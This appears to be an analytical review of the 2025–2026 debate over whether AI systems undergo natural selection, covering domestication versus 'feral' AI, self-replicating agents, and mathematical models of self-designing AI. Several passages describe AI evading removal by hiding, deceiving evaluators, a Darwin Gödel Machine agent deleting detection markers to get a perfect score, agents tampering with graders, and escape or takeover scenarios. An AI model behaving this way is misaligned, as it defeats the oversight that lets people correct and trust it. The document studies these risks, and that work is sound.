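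In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, argues that selection achieves little when offspring don't closely resemble their parents. Companies compete, and some found new companies, but a new company may not resemble its parent because a chief executive can't be copied. If each generation keeps half of what made its parent different, only a sixteenth is left after four generations, which gives selection little to build on. This is a problem for AI traits that developers rebuild from scratch with each new model, but not for traits passed on in copied weights.

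Darwinian evolution also needs a supply of new variants, and exact copying provides none. Boudry and Friederich regard most computer viruses as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution because some spread more than others but none of them mutate. AI has many variants, as the model families on Hugging Face show. Unlike in wild animals, people create most of these variants for a purpose. Engineers can also make larger changes than mutation usually does, because they partly understand what a change will do.

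Another scale is how smoothly fitness changes as traits change. If slightly longer legs make a wolf slightly more successful, selection can lengthen legs step by step, but if most small changes are fatal, the population gets stuck. AI is mixed in this respect. Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, and it works because a small step usually changes performance only a little. Small changes to the code around the model can do more damage, since one wrong character can stop a program from running. Popularity can also change abruptly. If most customers want only the best model, a tiny improvement that moves a model from second place to first could multiply its copies.

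Godfrey-Smith also asks how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than its circumstances. Hendrycks's example of web browsers suggests that software can fall anywhere on this scale. Microsoft's monopoly helped Internet Explorer, because some websites required it and users couldn't remove it from their computers. But it was slow, insecure and increasingly incompatible with other websites, and people eventually abandoned it for browsers such as Chrome. An AI assistant preinstalled on every phone of a popular brand may likewise spread at first because of the phone, and later have to survive on its own merits.

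Boudry and Friederich add that AI developers borrow freely from one another, which tangles lines of descent. They think this somewhat weakens natural selection. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, which discusses the 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, draws nearly the opposite lesson from borrowing. Bacteria can acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria without waiting for the right mutation, and an AI system might similarly find and incorporate useful code.

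The comparison with bacteria seems more persuasive. Borrowing makes it harder to say which lineage is more successful, but a resistance gene that moves between lineages still spreads because of what it does. A training method or a piece of code can spread for the same reason.

### Domesticated AI

Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference between AI and wild animals is that intelligent people guide AI's development. Engineers decide what to change and companies decide what to keep. Deciding what to keep matters more, they argue, because people could keep only the variants they wanted even if every variation were random.

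Some writers call AI domesticated because people control its reproduction, which is the usual test for animals. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates. AI passes easily, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

Critics accuse Hendrycks of changing what he means by "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that selection applies to AI, then predicts selfishness because selection often produces it in the wild. Dog breeding also meets the broad definition, but many breeds became meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding.

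This criticism is right, since Lewontin's conditions don't say which traits will spread, but Hendrycks can still argue that competition restricts what people can choose. Boudry and Friederich also stress that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Some breeders wanted vicious dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

Boudry and Friederich answer the argument from competition with the examples of aviation and nuclear power, which both became much safer while companies and countries competed. Passengers care a great deal about safety, so airlines publish their safety records and investigate every accident. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Regulation helped too. Boudry and Friederich expect regulators and customers to put similar pressure on AI companies.

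They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor because it has far more uses and so far more ways to go wrong. Its developers also don't fully understand how it works. They reply that plant and animal breeders didn't know how inheritance worked at the molecular level and still mostly got what they wanted, although an occasional potato variety was poisonous.

Aviation may be too favourable a comparison. Everyone hears about a plane crash, so in the simple model above, $d$ is close to one. Nobody may notice when an AI system gives a plausible wrong answer, and users may enjoy it when a system flatters them. The history of aviation is good evidence that competition can reward safety when customers can see how safe a product is.

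Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI system might work out what its breeders wanted and pretend to have those traits, but they point out that this explanation assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. For evolution to produce such a system, AI would have to become a little more deceptive in each of many generations without developers selecting against it. This is a reasonable reply to stories about scheming machines, but it doesn't rule out deception without scheming. Hendrycks notes that when people reward a system for answers they believe to be true, a system that shares their mistakes can do better than one that corrects them.

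### What happens if AI goes feral?

Boudry and Friederich's reassurance depends on people continuing to control how AI systems reproduce. An animal goes feral when it escapes human control and breeds on its own. AI systems would be feral in the same sense if they copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for money and processing time. In that case Boudry and Friederich, largely in agreement with Hendrycks, would expect many generations of such competition to produce systems that sought dominance and resisted being switched off.

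Boudry and Friederich illustrate this with Robotic Park, a thought experiment by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos about how an army could breed the ultimate soldier. Behind a high wall, millions of robots fight for control of a factory, and the winners use it to make more robots like themselves. They can't rule out that somebody might deliberately set up something like this, or that AI might escape by accident.

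*Getting Back to Nature*, a review of research on feral animals and plants, shows that domestication is not always one-way. Many domesticated animals and plants have gone feral, even though domestication can leave them less able to thrive in nature. AI agents might go feral more easily than dairy cows. Breeding cows for milk did nothing to prepare them for life in the wild, but developers train AI agents to write code and operate computers, which are skills an escaped agent would need.

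Boudry and Friederich think that blind selection might not take over even without human control. A very intelligent AI could plan its own successors, and they ask why it would rely on such a bumbling process instead. But a single planner is a special case. If several AI systems planned their successors and competed for the same computers, those whose plans produced the most copies would become more common, much as companies that make good choices tend to grow at the expense of others.

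### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, PNAS, April 2026) similarly distinguishes breeder scenarios, which correspond to domestication, from ecosystem scenarios, such as Tierra, in which people don't control reproduction.

They are more worried than Boudry and Friederich about where AI is heading. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that evolving AI could be dangerous long before it matched human intelligence. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates the mammals it infects, though it is about as simple as a living thing can be, if it is one at all.

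In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry discusses the paper's claim that some current methods are "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario. The main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system for improving AI agents that write code. It picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to produce a modified version, and tests the new version on programming tasks. Agents that do well can be picked and modified in turn. Because the agents use their coding skills to modify themselves, those that code better may also be better at making further improvements.

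Boudry replies, correctly, that people still determine which agents reproduce, because people chose the programming tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine is therefore still domesticated. People guide its variation less, however, because software now proposes the changes that engineers used to think up.

### Why breeding for intelligence might be different

Müller and colleagues think that AI developers could lose control of their systems, even though farmers have bred animals for thousands of years without losing control of them. Breeders selected cattle for milk and maize for bigger stalks, and neither trait helped the animals or plants escape. Developers, however, select AI for intelligence, the trait that allows people to control other species.

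Boudry answers that intelligence doesn't come with a desire to escape. Chess programs have far surpassed the best human players but are no harder to control than they were decades ago. He thinks a drive for dominance has to come either from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess programs show that a system can be very good at a task without being harder to control. But they have no information about the world beyond the board, so they couldn't deceive their owners or copy themselves to another computer even if something prompted them to. An AI agent that can write software and persuade people has more ways to cause trouble, whatever prompted it.

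Livestock breeders selected for docility as well as milk, and according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, domestic species became easier to control over time. AI developers can likewise select for obedience and intelligence together, which will be difficult only if the two conflict. Suppose a company can release either a model that scores 90 for usefulness and 60 for controllability, or one that scores 80 for both. If customers pay for usefulness and can't easily judge controllability, competition will push the company towards the more useful model.

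### Why imperfect control selects for escape

Antibiotics kill most of the bacteria they reach, and the survivors tend to be resistant. Müller and colleagues expect that any attempt to control evolving AI will likewise select for resistance unless it is completely effective.

Suppose a million ordinary copies of a self-copying AI program are running on the internet, along with 100 copies of a variant that is better at hiding. Each time security companies try to remove the program, they delete 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the variant's copies.

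| Clean-ups so far | Ordinary copies | Hiding copies | Share that hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 20% |
| 3 | 1 | 12.5 | 93% |

The clean-ups have removed all but about 13 copies. But nearly all the remaining copies are good at hiding, and if they multiply, the fourth clean-up will remove only about half of them. For this reason, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that the researchers want humans to have complete, centralised control over AI's reproduction.

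Something similar to natural selection could happen even if no AI system escapes human control. If a company tests its models for deception and discards the ones that fail, it keeps the honest models and any deceptive ones the test can't detect. How much this matters depends on whether the next models inherit the undetected trait.

Boudry accepts the argument about feral AI and thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually. But he expects an arms race with no final winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Defenders would also have well-behaved AI systems to help them hunt down the feral ones.

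Antivirus software is a better precedent than parasites. A parasite that kills its last host usually dies too, which limits how much harm it can do and still survive. AI systems would be limited in the same way only while they needed people.

### Who counts as a breeder?

Companies choose which AI systems to copy, but other people do too. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can copy and alter them. Boudry quotes Müller and colleagues arguing that this resembles ecology more than animal husbandry. A company may select for docility, but social media platforms can then select for engagement, and criminals can select for the ability to attack.

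Boudry points out that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of breeders, many of whom never thought they were breeding anything. He suggests that many selectors with different tastes make it less likely that all AI will end up with the same undesirable traits. If someone selects AI to be addictive, Boudry blames that person's desire for profit rather than blind evolution, just as people blame tobacco companies for cigarettes.

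That settles who is to blame, but not how much control anyone has. Many such cases fit what Darwin called unconscious selection. Someone who keeps the more agreeable of two chatbots isn't trying to make future chatbots more flattering, but millions of similar choices could have that effect, even if no user wants it. At that point nobody is directing the process, so it makes little practical difference whether we call it domestication or natural selection.

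### The exchange in July 2026

Boudry condensed his case into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be very dangerous, but said the researchers had overstated how close it was.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appealed to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. They argued that governments should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, because experts disagree about AI and some think it could destroy human society.

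Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responded that excessive caution can also kill. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more deaths from air pollution because countries burned fossil fuels instead. He allows that the principle is more defensible where a catastrophe really would be irreversible. He also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides agree on the most relevant policy.

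They disagree more sharply about testing. Müller and colleagues say that as AI systems become more complex, people will be able to judge them only by their behavior, and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model fails badly once in a million uses, a test of 10,000 uses has about a 99% chance of finding no such failure. At ChatGPT's estimated 2.5 billion prompts a day, the model would fail this way about 2,500 times daily.

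Boudry replies that dog breeders also judged dogs only by behaviour and appearance for thousands of years. They did, but when a company releases a model with a rare flaw, every copy has it, whereas a rare flaw in a dog affects only that dog.

Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves. They regard this ability as a possible route from breeding to an ecosystem scenario, but don't claim that it evolved. Boudry points out that today's AI has always been domesticated, but this history doesn't rule out AI leaving human control later.

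### Does selection act on whole AI systems?

Boudry's response also draws on *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, an essay in which the engineer Eric Drexler (2025) argues that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems facing pressure to survive. Training keeps changes to a model's weights that reduce its errors, and researchers keep designs and methods that produce useful models. A model never has to keep itself running to pass anything on in this process.

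An animal must survive to reproduce, so evolution has built everything in it, including its intelligence, around survival and reproduction. Drexler concludes that AI can be highly intelligent without these drives, though he doesn't conclude that it is safe. Developers select AI systems for pleasing people, as breeders did with dogs, and he worries that they will produce systems that are very good at giving people what they appear to want, even when it harms them. Social media feeds that maximise engagement already do something like this. He also accepts that economic pressures could produce systems that act to preserve themselves, and that language models can imitate the self-preserving behaviour in the human writing they learn from.

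Drexler's description fits what happens during a training run. Gradual changes to a model's weights belong in the transmission term of Price's equation, as retraining does. But companies then choose which whole models to release and how long to run them, and users influence those choices. GPT-4o lasted longer because users liked its warm manner, and this did not require it to want to survive.

A deployed language model's future spread can depend on how successfully it deceives people, if users prefer a model that misleads them in pleasant ways and companies keep or copy the models that users prefer. Boudry goes further than Drexler and denies that it depends on this at all. He is more convincing when he says that today's language models have not gone through the long history of competition that gave animals their drives.

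### When does an AI system become a lineage?

On 10 July 2026 PNAS published another letter about the paper. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, found the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but thought regulators would need something they could measure. They proposed checking every powerful AI deployment for five properties:

1. It can copy itself or start new instances of itself without human help.
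2. Its prompts, memories, tools, code or other components persist and pass to later versions.
3. It has ways to produce variation, such as rewriting its instructions, fine-tuning or merging with other models.
4. Something favours some variants over others, such as test scores, market success or the ability to avoid detection.
5. It has access to the outside world, for example through a web browser, cloud computers or robots.

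Inheritance, variation and differences in success are a restatement of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Selection doesn't require the other two properties, self-copying and outside access, but they affect whether people can stop it. A family of models on Hugging Face can inherit, vary and differ in success while people do all the copying, but an agent with all five properties could keep copying itself without people.

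Their example of a system with some of these properties is Continual Harness, in which an AI agent keeps revising its own prompt, skills and memory during one long run. These revisions give it variation and a form of inheritance. The agent would still need to make competing copies of itself before selection had a population to act on.

Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent for prompts, memories, tools and merged models, much as breeders keep pedigrees. They would also forbid agents from acquiring cloud computers or deploying themselves without supervision, and require that people be able to revoke every variant. These are mostly yes-or-no rules, and Rana and Singh don't specify in their letter how much inheritance or variation is too much. The records could also help researchers find out which traits lead some models to have more descendants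 than others.

### What the dispute means for ecological fit

Hendrycks and his critics agree that lacking an evolutionary history among other living things does not exempt AI from natural selection. Hendrycks points out that nothing in Price's equation refers to biology. Boudry and Friederich agree with Dennett that natural selection is substrate-neutral, and Müller and colleagues draw on decades of experiments with digital evolution. They disagree about how much control people have over AI's reproduction and how long people will keep that control.

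Someone might argue that AI is exempt from natural selection because people choose what to copy, as they do with domesticated species. This argument is separate from the one about ecological fit, because people can control the reproduction of something with a long ecological history, and something with no such history can reproduce without their control. The ancestors of maize grew wild among other plants for millions of years, yet farmers now control the crop's reproduction almost completely. A program in Tierra has no history with any living thing, and no person decides which of its copies survive.

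Human control can also end much faster than an ecological relationship can form. If somebody released a self-copying AI agent tomorrow, it would have no more to do with forests or soil than before, but people would no longer decide which of its variants left copies.

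## What would AI systems be selected for if they copied and maintained themselves?

If nobody chose which AI systems to copy, selection would favour traits that helped them spread and keep their hardware running. Being useful to people would remain an advantage only while people had something to offer in return and gave it mainly to the systems that helped them. Writers on AI risk disagree about how long that would last, and in 2026 some researchers began to model the question mathematically.

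### Doing without breeders

Selection could happen without human breeders if AI systems copied themselves, passed changes on to their copies, and got energy and hardware without needing anyone's permission. AI models have copied themselves in tests, but the other two conditions remain unmet. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine pass on changes to their own code, but people run the process. People also make, install and power the chips.

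An escaped agent could get around that last condition for a while by buying or stealing computing time. It would multiply on other people's machines but still need the human economy to keep them running. If a fifth of all servers failed each year and nobody replaced them, about a third would be left after five years and a tenth after ten. To do without people, AI systems would have to run mines, refineries, chip factories and power stations.

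### Substrate-needs convergence

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who write about the limits of controlling AI, have developed an argument, which they call substrate-needs convergence, about what would happen if machines did copy and maintain themselves. The substrate is the physical material that an AI system runs on.

The argument is that a self-maintaining AI would have to keep replacing parts as they wore out, and only its other parts could make the replacements. No two parts would be exactly alike, because they would store different software and noise in manufacturing would leave small physical differences. Some of these differences would help a part, or the equipment around it, last longer or get rebuilt more often, and those variants would become more common. The parts don't need to have goals for this to happen. Ellen counts any stable arrangement of hardware or software as "code"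 if it can affect the world, so selection could favour a physical quirk of a machine tool that isn't written in any program.

Making silicon chips requires toxic chemicals and temperatures of about 1,400°C, and the finished hardware can withstand a wider range of temperatures and pressures than the human body can. Ellen therefore expects that people could not survive most of the environmental changes that would help machines.

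Suppose one kind of chip factory releases hot, dirty water straight into a river, while another uses part of its output to cool and clean the water first. If the dirty kind builds 1.1 new factories for every 1.0 the clean kind builds, it will grow from half of all factories to about 72% in ten generations. The rivers get hotter, although no machine is trying to heat them. Designs that cope well with hot water then have an advantage, so the hotter rivers in turn affect how the machines evolve.

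According to the ecological argument, natural selection doesn't act on machines because they don't fit in with the rest of life. Landry and Ellen agree that machines don't fit in, but they think selection acts on them anyway and that the misfit makes the result dangerous. Mustoe finds it hard to imagine AI surviving because it is so at odds with natural systems. Landry and Ellen could answer that self-maintaining machines wouldn't have to survive in those systems as they are now, because the machines could change them, as cyanobacteria changed the air.

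Ellen thinks that fully self-maintaining AI would cause human extinction within a few hundred years at most. He supports this by noting that if energy use kept growing as it has over the past thousand years, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. But that growth would have to stop before then, so this is a better reason to expect energy use to level off than to expect any particular kind of AI. Ellen also doesn't expect such AI in the next few years, because making automated systems work without people takes a lot of tinkering. He mentions Igor Krawczuk's argument that companies may never build it, because human workers are adaptable and can be laid off in a downturn, while a chain of automated factories can't.

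### Could the machines keep themselves from changing?

Some critics think that the error checking computers already do would prevent selection from starting. A superintelligent AI might keep many protected copies of its goals, compare them regularly, and update only its knowledge. One critic expected any remaining selection to be too weak to measure before the sun died.

Ellen replies that corrupted files are the easy case. A perfect copy of a program can still do harm in a situation nobody tested, and a system that keeps learning has no fixed original to compare itself with. Its controller would have to predict what new code will do in a world too complicated to compute in advance, and something else would have to correct errors in the controller. Ellen also argues that evolution would occur if even one of the quadrillions of variants ever had an advantage.

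A variant with an advantage can still disappear if checks remove it faster than it spreads, so that last claim is too strong. Suppose a variant makes 1% more copies than the standard version in each cycle, and checks delete 5% of them. It then leaves 1.01 × 0.95 = 0.96 copies for every one the standard version leaves, and dies out. If the checks delete only 0.5%, it leaves 1.005 and slowly spreads. Ellen gives good reasons to think some variants would be hard to detect, but the outcome depends on how many would escape and how quickly they would multiply. He hasn't estimated either, and admits the calculations are beyond him.

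Critics also ask how a single AI without rivals could evolve. Ellen answers that it would be a population of parts. But a human body is also a population of parts, and its cells mostly cooperate for decades. Children start again from a single cell, which leaves most of their parents' rogue cells behind. Machines might do something similar by rebuilding themselves from a trusted copy. Ellen doubts that they could, because much of what he counts as code would be spread across the hardware and no single file would contain it. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show that the differences in hardware would be large enough, or last through enough rounds of manufacturing, to cause the changes he fears.

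### Symbiosis, space and inevitability

Selection could also favour machines that live in partnership with people. Ellen agrees that variants of machine code could become symbiotic, but he expects their partners to be other machines. He thinks people would be the parasites, because they would take energy and materials from machines that did every kind of work better. He expects selection to remove any safety systems that people might build into the machines, and compares such systems to a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria. His argument works if people have nothing left to offer, which is true by assumption once AI needs no one. But people may still have something to offer AI that can do most things for itself but needs them to repair a power grid.

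Another suggestion is that machines might leave Earth for space, where there is plenty of sunlight and no oxygen or water to corrode them. Ellen thinks it unsound to assume that an AI that started on Earth would stop using its resources. He seems to be right, because machines that left would not stop the remaining ones from multiplying, just as cane toads remained in Queensland after others spread west.

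The weakest part of the argument is the step from selection pressure to certain extinction. One critic objected that the second law of thermodynamics also makes human extinction inevitable, so it matters a great deal how long the process takes. Ellen wants a guarantee that the chance of AI-caused extinction over about 500 years is acceptably low, and he thinks the limits of prediction rule this out. He may be right, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that disaster will happen. He also argues that a goal can't last if it stops the AI from maintaining itself, but that would still allow many other goals. Natural selection has acted on our ancestors for billions of years, and people still pursue goals other than survival and reproduction, such as playing the piano.

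### Programs that design their own successors

Landry and Ellen argue in words, whereas Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, proves theorems about a simplified case in which AI programs write the programs that replace them. Mutations in DNA are mostly small, and later mutations can reverse them, but an AI might design a successor that has little in common with itself. Harris therefore represents programs as points on an endlessly branching tree. Branches lead from each program to the successors it might design, and evolution never returns to an earlier point.

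The population changes according to the rule

$$y_n(t+1) = \sum_m Q_{nm}\,f_m\,y_m(t)$$

where $y_n(t)$ is the amount of program $n$ in generation $t$, $Q_{nm}$ is the probability that program $m$ designs program $n$, and $f_m$ is the fitness of program $m$. Harris defines fitness as the amount of computing resources that people allocate to a program's successors. People don't control what a program designs, but they do control whether its designs get to run.

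Fitness does not necessarily rise over time in such a model. If every program designs exactly one successor, the population always consists of a single program, so there are no alternatives to select among, and each program could be worse than the last.

Among alternative programs, a program's own fitness matters less in the long run than the fitness of the programs it designs. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 0.5, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. If each starts with one unit, A's line has 2 units in the next generation and B's has 1. A generation later, A's line has 1 unit and B's has 1.5, and in the generation after that, A's has 0.5 and B's has 2.25. Harris calls the long-run growth factor of a program's descendants its lineage exponent, which here is 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B. A descendant can't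 have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's line includes the descendant's.

Harris's own example is a tree in which every program designs one of two successors with equal probability, one slightly fitter than itself and one slightly less fit. The original program has a fitness of 1, its two successors have 1.5 and 0.5, and the next four have 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25. The steps keep halving, so fitness can approach 2 but never reach it. The rule above gives the following:

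| Generation | Share descended from the fitter first successor | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 75% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 90% | 1.45 |
| 4 | 96% | 1.55 |

Some descendants of the less fit first successor are fitter than it is, but even the best only approach a fitness of 1. Its lineage exponent is therefore 1, compared with 2 for the other branch, so its share of the population shrinks towards zero.

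Harris needs two assumptions to guarantee that fitness rises on other trees too. There must be an upper limit to the fitness programs can reach, and every program must have at least a fixed chance, η (eta), of producing a "locked" copy that only ever copies itself. Locked copies preserve the success the population has already had, even if the other successors fail. With both assumptions, average fitness approaches the highest value the population can reach, and almost all programs end up close to it. Without the upper limit, a large share of the programs can repeatedly have very low fitness. Without locking, average fitness can keep going up and down, even if programs have a fixed chance of producing a successor at least as fit as themselves.

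The programs do not necessarily become good for people. Harris considers a case in which people reward programs partly for real ability and partly for deceiving their evaluators. If ability can add up to 10 units of fitness and deception up to 3, then under the same two assumptions the population moves towards 13 units, so both traits increase as far as they can. This result also requires the two traits to be independent and their effects on fitness to add up. If deceiving people took effort away from useful work, the population might evolve less deception.

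Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs could still exploit flaws in the tests, but they would gain nothing by fooling a person. This advice applies only while people allocate the computing resources. The theorems about lineages could still hold if programs obtained resources for themselves, with $f$ standing for those resources, but each program's fitness would have to stay fixed. That is less plausible when programs compete for the same computers. Harris's model also leaves out communication between AI systems and the borrowing of code from other lineages.

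### Designed changes are faster, but faster towards what?

Engineers already pass improvements from one model to the next. If AI systems took over this work, they could design improvements and pass them on to their successors instead of waiting for lucky mutations. To find out how much difference this makes, Lo and Zhao compared three ways a population can adjust after its environment changes (*Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, 2026).

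In Lo and Zhao's model, each generation meets one of two conditions at random. One action succeeds in the first condition and another in the second, and individuals that choose wrongly leave no offspring. A lineage whose members all choose the same action eventually dies out, so the best policy is to split them between the two actions in proportion to how often each succeeds. The best proportion for one of the actions starts at 40% and then changes permanently to 60%. When it changes, only one individual in 10,000 already follows the new policy. Lo and Zhao measured how long the population takes to eliminate 99% of the loss in growth caused by the old policy.

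| Kind of change | How the old lineage changes in each generation | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | It doesn't; the better lineage gradually replaces it | 145 |
| Lamarckian | It learns, closing 10% of the remaining gap, and passes this on | 22 |
| Agent-directed | It also makes a new variant of itself, which closes up to half of the gap before learning begins | 6.2 |

Selection operates in all three cases. Darwinian change is slow mainly because the better lineage starts out rare, and it would never happen if no system had the new behaviour. Learning lets the old lineage improve without being replaced by a rival. The loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so removing 99% of the loss means reducing the gap to a tenth of its original size. Closing 10% of the remaining gap each generation takes 22 generations, because 0.9^22 is about 0.1. An agent that makes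 ten variants and keeps the best needs 3.9 generations, but each additional variant helps less.

Designed change can be slower than blind selection. If learning closed 1% of the gap in each generation, Lamarckian change would take 223 generations, longer than Darwinian change. Lo and Zhao prove that the order in the table holds in the long run if learning is fast enough. In this example, learning must close more than about 8% of the gap per generation.

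Speed also doesn't help if the test that the agents use to judge their variants rewards the wrong thing. Suppose the correct proportion is 60% but the test rewards 65%. The agents' scores will improve as they move quickly to 65%, and then they will stay there. Making more variants only gets them there sooner. Something like this happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine, when an agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that its developers used to detect invented tool use.

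Selection can eventually correct the mistake, because the lineage at 60% still leaves more offspring. But its advantage is only about half a percent per generation. If the lineage started as one in 10,000 of the population, it would take roughly 1,700 generations to reach half.

Selection favours only the behaviour that leaves the most copies. In Lo and Zhao's example, that behaviour happens to be the right answer, but in a population of self-maintaining machines it might be something people would hate. The comparison of speeds doesn't require people to allocate computing resources, though Lo and Zhao's recommendations do require that people can reject unsafe changes.

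### When would helping people be an advantage?

In a companion paper, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when selection would favour AI systems that help people at some disadvantage to themselves. A general benefit to humanity isn't enough, because unhelpful kinds of AI share in it without the disadvantage, like the organisms that enjoy the garden without working on it.

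Helpfulness can spread if people mainly reward the systems that helped them. Lo and Zhao focus on repairs. Copies of the same model share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable all of them at once. If people restore the helpful copies first, helping works like insurance, because helpful systems copy themselves slightly less in normal times but are restored first after a disaster.

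When repairs are the only thing people offer, selection favours a lineage that takes the helpful action this share of the time:

$$f_A^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\frac{1-s}{2s-1} - (1-p)\frac{h_A/h_H}{2s-1}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a shared failure in each AI generation, and $c$ is the fraction of its resources that an AI instance spends on helping. People restore helpful instances with probability $s$ and mistakenly restore unhelpful ones with probability $1-s$, where $s$ is more than a half. $h_A$ is the AI's capacity to restore itself, and $h_H$ is people's capacity to restore it. If the formula gives a value below zero or above one, the share is zero or one, respectively.

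For example, suppose shared failures occur in 5% of generations and helping costs 10% of resources.

| How accurately people choose which instances to restore | AI's capacity to restore itself, relative to people's | Share of helpful actions that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 95% | 0 | 45% |
| 95% | 0.2 | 24% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0% |
| 70% | 0 | 0% |

Even an AI that depends completely on people for repairs gains nothing from helping them if they can't tell which systems helped. If people can tell with 95% accuracy, helpfulness still disappears once AI can restore itself about 42% as well as people can. People can do better by also rewarding helpful systems in normal times. At the same accuracy, a reward worth 12% of an instance's normal output more than makes up for the 10% it loses by helping, and selection then favours helping all the time.

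Lo and Zhao count only help that leaves the AI with fewer resources. Work that customers pay for already brings in resources, so selection could favour it without any insurance. The model therefore has little relevance to an AI that writes useful software for money, and more to one that could choose to spend part of its income on public health.

The arrangement can also break down by itself. AI lineages may put resources into their own repair systems once those give more protection for the same resources. If the AI population grows while the amount of human help stays fixed, each system may get too little help to matter. People may also lose interest in checking which AI systems are helpful, because checking takes effort and everyone benefits whether or not they check.

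While people still decide which AI systems to deploy, they can penalise unhelpful ones directly, but a harsher penalty isn't always better. Suppose helping reduces the number of copies an AI makes by 10%, pretending to help reduces it by 15%, escaping from human control reduces it by 20%, and evaluators misjudge one instance in ten. If people cut the copies of apparently unhelpful instances by 10%, openly unhelpful AIs end up with the most copies. If the cut is 30%, helpful AIs do. If it is 90%, pretenders do, because honest helpers are sometimes penalised by mistake and successful pretenders never are. Lo and Zhao mention an evaluation at OpenAI in 2026 in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their activity trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. This shows that such behaviour can arise, but not that selection among AI systems produced it.

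These results about penalties depend on people allocating computing resources. Once people no longer do so, helpfulness lasts only if it still brings an advantage. Suppose a fully helpful type leaves 5% fewer copies per generation than an unhelpful one, and people no longer treat helpful systems any better. After 50 AI generations, which could be a single human generation, the helpful type's size relative to the unhelpful one is about 8% of what it was at the start. The decline can also be slow enough to miss. In simulations where people still favoured helpful systems when making repairs, the average share of helpful actions was at least 87% after 50 AI generations, although it was on its way down to between 20% and 48%.

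AI systems may also help people, but too little for them to survive. In the model, an AI population that can't restore itself can't drive people to extinction, because as people become fewer, failures go unrepaired and the AI population shrinks too. If AI can keep growing without human help, the outcome can depend on chance. In 1,000 simulations that differed only in their random failures, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing in 52% of cases. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts, since nobody knows the real values of most of the quantities in the model.

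Lo and Zhao assume, without deriving it, that AI activity harms people whenever it doesn't help them. Landry and Ellen suggest it might, because of the heat, chemicals and materials that machines need. The amount of harm would depend on how many machines there were, how they were built, and whether they shared rivers and land with people.
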